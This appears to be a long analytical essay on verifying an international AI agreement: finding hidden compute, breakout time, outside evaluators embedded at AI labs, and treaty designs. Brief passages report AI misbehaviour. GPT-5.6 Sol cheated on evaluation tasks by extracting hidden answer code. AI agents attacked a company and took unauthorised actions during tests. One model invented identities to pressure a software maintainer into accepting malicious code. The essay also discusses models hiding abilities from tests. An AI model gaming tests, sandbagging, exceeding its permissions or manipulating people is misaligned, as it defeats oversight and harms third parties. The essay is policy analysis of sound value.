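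Arnold argues that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models, partly because of better algorithms. It surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Conversely, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence.

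The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing advanced models, some at several sites. Chinese companies publish many of their models but are probably harder to infiltrate. Each country also has reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who learns how advanced a project is may also steal the means to catch up. And if progress comes in sudden bursts, a warning may arrive too late.

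Inspections would address part of this critique, because inspectors could examine a declared model directly instead of guessing its abilities from the number of chips. They would help much less with undeclared models. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the system that Arnold criticises, are more confident about espionage. They write that a spy could follow the work of most AI companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. That may be true of companies, but a state hiding a project from inspectors would presumably not use Slack to discuss it.

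A stronger reply is that large AI projects are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. The proposal also considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case a state has secretly converted one into a data centre.

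How visible a site is depends greatly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate what sites of different sizes would look like, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Chips | Power (megawatts) | Outward signs | Chance of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Good, mainly by satellite |
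| 1,000 | About 1 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure is based only on this analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

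Sales records reveal more about who owns chips than about where they are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further tracing.

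That is many more than a secret project would need. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates that about 19,800 chips could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years, roughly 50 times the common estimate for GPT-4. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs larger than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Another proposal sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup>, which the hundred chips in a single container could reach in about five months at the same speed per chip. A state can break a stricter limit with fewer chips, which makes its hidden sites harder to find.

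A state could also divide its 20,000 chips among at least ten sites of 2,000, each inside a factory or other large user of electricity. Each group would draw about 3.3 megawatts. "Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring" estimates that fewer than a thousand sites in the United States use more than five times that much power. If there were a thousand such sites and ten contained hidden chips, inspectors would have to visit about 260 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would be a large operation but a possible one.

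Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because better methods of training across several sites could let scattered groups of chips train a model together. They also note that few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Tracking would still miss any chips a state hid before it began. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests starting early for this reason, perhaps with a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines.

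The people working on a secret project can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A rival could notice if a country's best AI researchers disappeared from public view. This clue will become less useful if AI does more of the research and secret projects need fewer people.

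A state's products may also reveal a hidden project. If a company's public models suddenly improve much faster than its declared staff and chips would explain, an undeclared model may be doing some of the research. But a state could hold back those improvements, and if it used the hidden model only for espionage, outsiders might see no sign of it.

Most of these traces reveal chips and buildings, so they make a secret data centre risky to build. But a state with large declared data centres can train an undeclared model in them. Inspectors would also have to account for how the chips in those centres are used before they could have much confidence that no such model exists.

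### Breakout time

Even a project that hides nothing may be close to the threshold. Suppose inspectors have found every chip and tested every model, and all the models pass. All four RAND claims may be true, and the project could still start training a dangerous model the next day.

Nuclear analysts measure this kind of danger by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium stockpile to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran expanded its programme. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow,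 even though IAEA inspectors were still visiting both plants. Inspections of declared sites may not protect a country whose rivals think it is too close to a bomb.

The equivalent for AI is the time a project would need to produce a model over the threshold. If this takes *C* operations, and the project has *n* chips that each perform *r* useful operations a second, the training takes

*C* / (*n* × *r*)

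seconds. With the chip speed assumed in "Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring", 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take 20,000 chips two years, 200,000 chips about 73 days, and a million chips about 15 days. An open project with a million chips could therefore do in two weeks what a secret one with 20,000 would need two years for.

A state without enough data centres would have to build them first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest construction of a data centre for advanced AI so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of one that uses a gigawatt of power will take twelve. A leading AI power would not face this delay because it already has its data centres.

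Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Analysts can calculate how quickly a given number of centrifuges will enrich a given stockpile, but nobody knows exactly how many computing operations it takes to cross a threshold such as fully automated AI research. That number falls as developers find better methods, which AI increasingly helps them do. Post-training could also shorten breakout time if a certified model is already near the threshold.

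AI breakout may be harder than nuclear breakout in one way. A country that has enriched uranium to 5 per cent, as for a power station, has already done about 70 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade. In AI, each further improvement from a larger main training run tends to take several times as much computing power as the last, so a state that relied only on larger runs might still have most of the work to do.

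A country with enough weapons-grade uranium still has to build a warhead, though, which may take months or longer. A developer can copy a finished model to other data centres and start using it the same day, so rivals would have less time to respond after the breakout.

Breakout time can also shrink while both sides obey an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes. With computing power assumed to double every six months, catching up would take 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. A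 monitoring system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later.

Gan also works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. If the other country has *w* months in which to respond, inspectors must be able to detect a secret programme at an average rate of at least

*m* = 0.383 / *w*

findings a month. The figure 0.383 reflects how tempting it is to cheat, given the model's assumed costs and benefits. At 12 months, *m* is about 0.032, and the inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet, though a country that tried it anyway would still succeed about two times in three. When *w* falls to 5.7 months, the countries need about twice as much monitoring. In the main example, the cost exceeds what they gain from the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs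 half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months.

Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism would also affect certificates, because a state could shorten its breakout time by buying more chips without changing its certified model.

A rival would have to add this risk to its doubts about present models. If it sees a 15 per cent chance that the project will cross the threshold before the certificate expires, and that risk is independent of the others, its total doubt rises from 12 to about 25 per cent.

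Inspectors can respond by checking more often. The IAEA aims to check unused highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium about once a month, because a state could turn them into bomb components within days or weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which would take much more work to turn into bomb components, the interval is a year. If an AI project could break out in two weeks, inspectors would have to check it more often than every two weeks, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon.

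Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the chips between tests. If this monitoring were almost real-time, a cheating state would have to gain a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

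## What outside evaluators are able to check today

Monitoring chips that closely would require inspectors or instruments to stay on site, and no state lets a rival do this. In the autumn of 2026, however, two American AI companies agreed to give outside evaluators desks in their offices. The terms show how much a developer will reveal to evaluators it has chosen to let in.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

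In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how models were trained as well as the finished products. The same month, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the access Amodei had described.

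Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material, and information about model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

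Earlier terms were much more restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they saw only Anthropic's own report and that the company could have blocked their review, though it made no redactions.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ran from August to October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, Bot Mutiny reports. According to Brinsa, they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. They were therefore auditing Anthropic's measurements rather than testing its models. They also learned when certain unreleased models became available to most employees. Inspectors looking for undeclared models would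 want a list of such dates and a way to check that it was complete.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through the study. Inspectors trying to account for a project's chips would need similar figures. Anthropic could also redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative.

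*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like METR's would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

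METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) lists individuals, charities and government bodies such as the British institute AISI among METR's funders. The lack of donations from AI companies may reassure an American company's critics, but a Chinese developer could reasonably object to inspectors funded by a foreign government.

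### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Their tasks differ, as do the limits on their work:

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
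| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal activity of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

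Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Transluce has six weeks for its pilot with OpenAI, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

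In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not keep that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. If so, the accord gives companies a lot of freedom in how they treat their auditors.

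These assignments mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards work. None is meant to establish whether a model falls below a capability threshold, so even a very favorable report would not certify the model as non-threatening.

Some outside evaluators can now examine more of a company's work than before. Most earlier testing gave them only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents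 inside each company, so the exercise is one of the closest precedents for inspecting a whole project. But METR had to rely on each company to say which models were the most capable.

### How much access evaluators usually get

Most outside evaluators see far less than METR does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. It relates these to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely.

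| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read its reasoning, try checkpoints and a version that does not refuse | Outline of training topics, summary of its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also its test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
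| 3 | Also examine and alter its internal activity and choose their own training methods | Also full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

In practice, evaluations often fall short of even the first level. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model, or repeat tests that went wrong. They may find only the obvious problems. These limits matter more for certification than for ordinary safety work, because a model with an ability the evaluators missed gets the same passing result as a model without it.

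At the beginning of 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the third level on a model with secret weights, though Goodfire's work at OpenAI may come close. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the second level safely, using secure connections, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. They acknowledge that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from its next-word probabilities, and that someone who tests several companies' models may carry knowledge from one company to another. A company can sue an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a lawsuit against a rival government would fail.

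Even good access does not guarantee a usable result. In June, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The first estimate is well below the 160-hour limit in the earlier expiry-date example, and the last is far above it.

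METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend. Relying on the developer's scores is sensible when a company is cooperating, but an inspector could not clear a model based on the inspected state's own scores. METR also warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

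### Tests by governments

The British and American institutes have more standing than a non-profit, but they too depend on invitations. In November 2024 they published their first joint test of an unreleased model, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and both times the institutes warned that they had had limited time.

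CAISI, the American institute, now has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a presidential order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Security agencies and CAISI would use the time to test the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because it might reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks, but a treaty could not easily use a threshold that only one side knew.

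Since April 2024, the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. A private company can therefore have its model tested with questions that are state secrets. This is easier to arrange when the developer and the testers are subject to the same government's secrecy laws.

Politics can also damage a testing body's credibility. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, written with AISI, came out in July. A foreign government would have reason to doubt that it was seeing all of CAISI's results.

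Testing can itself be dangerous. In August, AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, though it knew of no resulting harm. In one AISI test, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. If something similar happened during an inspection, the state that built the model and the state that ran the test could blame each other.

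### Joint exercises among allies

Inspectors from two states would also have to agree on how to run a test. Several governments have practised this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union founded in 2024. The United States and Britain are members, but China is not.

In the first exercise, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its ability to stick to a given text, and several languages. They found that small differences in method, and in how each team optimised the model to run, could affect the scores. Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the reliability of using another model to mark the answers.

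The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. The participants said they were mainly trying to understand problems with the testing methods and were less interested in the scores.

Conditions for these exercises were close to ideal. The governments were friendly, the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and nobody had much to gain from a particular score. If scores can vary between teams even then, states would be wise to agree on the details of a test before a certificate depends on it.

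### Testing a competitor's models

Competitors have tested each other's models on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's already released models, with some safeguards relaxed. Each published its findings, including unflattering ones. Neither received the other's weights, and they tested for behaviour such as deception and willingness to help with misuse. The exercise shows that rivals will accept some outside testing when little depends on the result.

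A government can do much more with a rival's open-weight models, and it needs no permission. In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had run on its own servers. The best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model with public weights.

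If a model has open weights, evaluators can test it without the developer watching or seeing the questions. They can fine-tune it as often as they like to look for hidden abilities, and years later they can retest the same file with better methods. The developer might still have trained the model to hide something before publishing it, but could not have known every test the model would face. As with any declared model, the developer might also be holding back a stronger one.

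Politics is another reason to be cautious about low scores. The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates. Inspectors should worry about missing a dangerous ability, but a government that wants to announce a rival's weakness has less reason to search hard for its strengths. CAISI's scientists may well have ignored this pressure. Asia Society still thinks such politicised assessments make CAISI an awkward partner for talks with China, even though its expertise would be indispensable.

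In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and automated AI research. It set yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable danger, and found that no model crossed a red line. But the Chinese government has no body with clear authority to evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society.

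Chinese evaluators also have less access than American ones. The best American models have secret weights, so outsiders can usually reach them only through the developer's service. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. American inspectors can learn a good deal about China's published models without a treaty, but China would need one to examine the best American models as closely. This might give China a reason to want inspections, or the United States a reason to refuse them.

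Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American institutions set the standards for American products, and that access to the strongest models follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. From Beijing, an evaluation system that relies on closed American models looks inseparable from the interests of the companies that sell them. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to design tests jointly, on the assumption that states may try to evade them. He thinks a one-off certificate would be inadequate because models change quickly and may detect when they are being tested.

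### What inspectors could borrow

Under Apollo Research's rule about employees' statements, if OpenAI declines to confirm something an engineer has said, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its findings. A similar rule would be useful between states that distrust each other. An inspected state would have to either put its claims on record, where evidence might later prove them false, or visibly decline to. Inspectors need such definite claims, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not normally make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

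Anthropic's idea of setting redaction categories in advance could also make refusals more informative. If a treaty listed everything a state could withhold, withholding anything else would be a breach. The list would have to be short and exact, because a category as broad as model architecture could cover much of what inspectors need to see.

The number of people needed is also manageable. Six residents at each of a dozen companies would total 72 people, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs a few hundred inspectors. OpenAI has the right to approve individual assessors, much as states can reject particular IAEA inspectors.

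Other features of today's testing would be much harder to transfer. METR relies on Anthropic to keep honest records and on the company's engineers to volunteer information that an outsider would not know to ask for. An inspected state could instruct its engineers to answer only what they are asked. An inspectorate would also attract spies. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. It believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. Intelligence agencies would presumably try harder if an inspectorate held several countries' secrets.

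Anthropic says it redacted material that could speed up other developers. It could show this material to METR, which does not build competing models. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Chinese inspectors would be asking for the same kind of material on behalf of a government whose companies compete with Anthropic.

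## Proposals for using evaluations in an agreement between states

How much secret material inspectors would need depends on how an agreement uses test scores. A treaty that halts a project whenever a model fails relies far more on the test than one that caps computing power and uses tests to adjust the cap. The table compares four designs. As before, a model passes by scoring low.

| Design | What a pass permits | What a fail triggers | Premises that matter most |
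|---|---|---|---|
| Test as trigger | The project continues as it likes until the next test | A pause or extra duties | Nearly all seven, above all a measurable threshold and honest performance |
| Computing limits first | Nothing beyond the limits | A pause in training or lower limits | No hidden model, and no quick way to make one |
| Test as one check among several | Large-scale use of the model | Safeguards and another test | Good elicitation and honest performance, while other checks cover the rest |
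| Pacing | Use of the latest update | A block on the update, or a shift of staff and chips to other work | Slow growth, and inspectors who see every model |

### A pause when a model crosses the line

The simplest agreement would let states develop AI freely until a test showed that a model had a listed ability, such as hacking at a certain level. They would then have to pause or accept extra duties. The rule would restrict only the abilities that states fear, so it would allow a huge but harmless model and restrict a dangerous one even if it took little computing power to train. It would also still cover the same abilities when developers found more efficient training methods.

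Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger the pause. A government whose model fails the hacking test learns that it has a useful weapon just when the treaty requires it to stop. They also object that there is no way to verify such a treaty.

States have, however, given up weapons that their armed forces wanted. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites two examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 obliged Washington and Moscow to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. The parties to each treaty could check what the others were giving up, so the lack of verification is the more serious of the two objections. It is also harder to overcome for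 AI than for warships, because a government that promises to stop using a model can keep a copy of the weights.

The trigger also comes late, because developers have to train a dangerous model before a test can show that it is dangerous. MIRI's draft points out that once such a model exists, a treaty has to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one, which requires more intrusive inspection. The test also won't trigger a pause if the model hides its ability.

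Scher and Thiergart would ideally have an international body approve dangerous projects on the basis of a safety case. They study limits on computing power instead, because they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for such approvals.

### Limits on computing power

MIRI's draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of the estimated total for DeepSeek's R1. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a state would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that existed before the agreement could stay in use, but nobody could train one further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

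States would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s could reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Inspectors can calculate the size of a training run in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run, so they can stop it before a dangerous model exists. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a capability test, but this doesn't reduce the number of operations used in training.

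This approach becomes less effective over time because the same amount of computing power produces more capability every year. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a training run at the limit after three years would match one that used 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI. Inspectors would enforce that ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which are far less exact than counting chips.

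Existing models could also keep getting stronger without breaking the limit on further training. For a model originally trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> is 1 per cent of the original training compute. Several of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed require less than a tenth of that, and a better scaffold would not count as training at all.

Tests have a supporting role in the treaty. Its technical body could evaluate models trained within the limits, pause a run if the results were worrying, and propose lower limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Passing a test would not entitle a developer to a larger run. If inspectors overlooked an ability, the mistake would do less damage than under a test-triggered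 pause, because the models would still be fairly small.

If a state broke the rules, the others could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as a provocation. In effect, this would write the threat of sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy" into law, with a red line defined by something that can be counted. A nuclear power might not keep this promise after its data centres were bombed.

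MIRI acknowledges that there is no political will for the agreement, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the halt might last for decades. Some models already exceeded the limits in August 2025, and states would find the limits harder to accept as people came to rely on stronger models. But the plan might eventually give tests a larger role, since MIRI suggests that evaluations might catch up if progress slowed.

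### Tests as one check among several

Baker and colleagues argue that verification requires mostly the same mechanisms whatever the rule. Inspectors have to identify which models, data and code a project used, and can then run whatever tests the treaty calls for. One of their example rules would require developers to test how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the danger looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it, and show through further tests that it had done so, before using the model on a large scale.

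The RAND paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole project:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the first three until engineers have made substantial progress.

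Another proposal is a graduated response to unclear findings. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. This is sensible because many failed tests will be false alarms, and a state can reverse a mistaken pause but not a mistaken air strike. In the invented example with 1,000 models, 45 of the 125 that failed were harmless.

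Harack and colleagues similarly combine model tests with chip counts and samples of a model's everyday work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, considers how this might work between the United States and China. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that some mechanisms are more mature than others. It also examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims.

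Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that the model running on particular chips, perhaps for a company's own research, has passed certain evaluations. This ties the test result to the model in use. Dong proposes that someone other than the developer hold tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Researchers on both sides have therefore made similar proposals, although neither government has adopted the idea.

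### Pacing and whole-lab inspection

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two proposals from that summer define "pacing" more precisely.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes that CAISI write guidelines with thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider how to move staff and chips from that research to other work, such as making AI safer, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or spreading existing AI. IFP does not think such a shift is justified yet, and it expects that even paced development might be much faster than today's.

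Crossing a threshold would cost a company less than a pause would, because the company could keep earning money with its chips. That should weaken the temptation to cheat. But the chips would stay ready for use, so a state that left the agreement could return to automated research very quickly.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", an idea it credits to Hendrycks. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. AI agents would help them search. The inspectors could not change anything in these systems.

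These inspectors would measure how much a model improved during post-training. If the gain was too large, they could block the model's deployment or forbid the training methods that produced the gain. Training for safety or for narrow fields such as medicine could continue. The inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop them from launching training runs. This would let inspectors watch automated research directly instead of inferring it from one model's test score.

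Measuring a gain is in some ways easier than measuring an absolute level. If the inspectors' methods bring out only half of a model's time horizon both before and after an update, they would measure 10 hours and then 12 when the true figures were 20 and 24, but they would still correctly measure a 20 per cent gain. They would underestimate the gain if the developer hid ability only in the newer version. Small gains also compound, and ten updates of 10 per cent each would make the horizon 2.6 times as long. An agreement would therefore need to limit total growth as well as the gain from each update.

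The proposal depends heavily on inspectors seeing every model. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could find hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales records with declared chips, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. This seems optimistic given Koopmanschap and Barten's guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that this would change little because spies can already steal them. It cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads in each other's military bases. But inspectors who read a company's code and messages would learn how to build its models, while counting warheads does not teach anyone how to build a better one. They would also have a legal right to most of the information that spies now get piecemeal and at some risk. If two states inspected each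 other's companies, the state whose companies knew more would lose more.

IFP would rather develop better verification technology first. It warns that, without it, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It estimates, optimistically, that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of the problem. AI Frontiers argues instead that human inspectors could start now and give the technology time to develop. That may be right if both governments are frightened enough to open their companies to each other, but neither has shown any sign of it.

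### When layers multiply

Combining checks can greatly increase the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a state trains a secret model in a declared data centre. It has a 20 per cent chance of evading the devices that monitor data between chips and a 5 per cent chance of evading the power sensors. If the two chances are independent, it evades both with a probability of

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1 per cent.

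The checks may share a weakness, however. Both sets of devices might send their readings to the same computer for analysis, and a state that deceived this computer would defeat them together. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of this, which the original 20 and 5 per cent already include. The remaining chances of evasion are then 16 per cent for the first check and 1 per cent for the second. If these are independent whenever the computer is sound, the chance that both checks fail is

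0.04 + (0.16 × 0.01) / 0.96 ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 per cent, more than four times the first answer. It could rise to 5 per cent at most, the evasion rate of the better check.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but some of them depend on the same things. The data interceptors and the sensors both depend on secure computers that each side trusts. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a state had a 50 per cent chance of evading each layer, and the layers were independent, it would evade all six 1.6 per cent of the time. If the layers instead fell into three independent groups (chips, external devices and people), and those within a group always failed together, it would evade all six 12.5 per cent of the time.

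Layers of verification can also reinforce each other. A state needs engineers to fake its power readings, and every extra engineer is another possible whistleblower. A treaty may therefore gain more from adding a whistleblower programme to its sensors than from adding a second kind of sensor.

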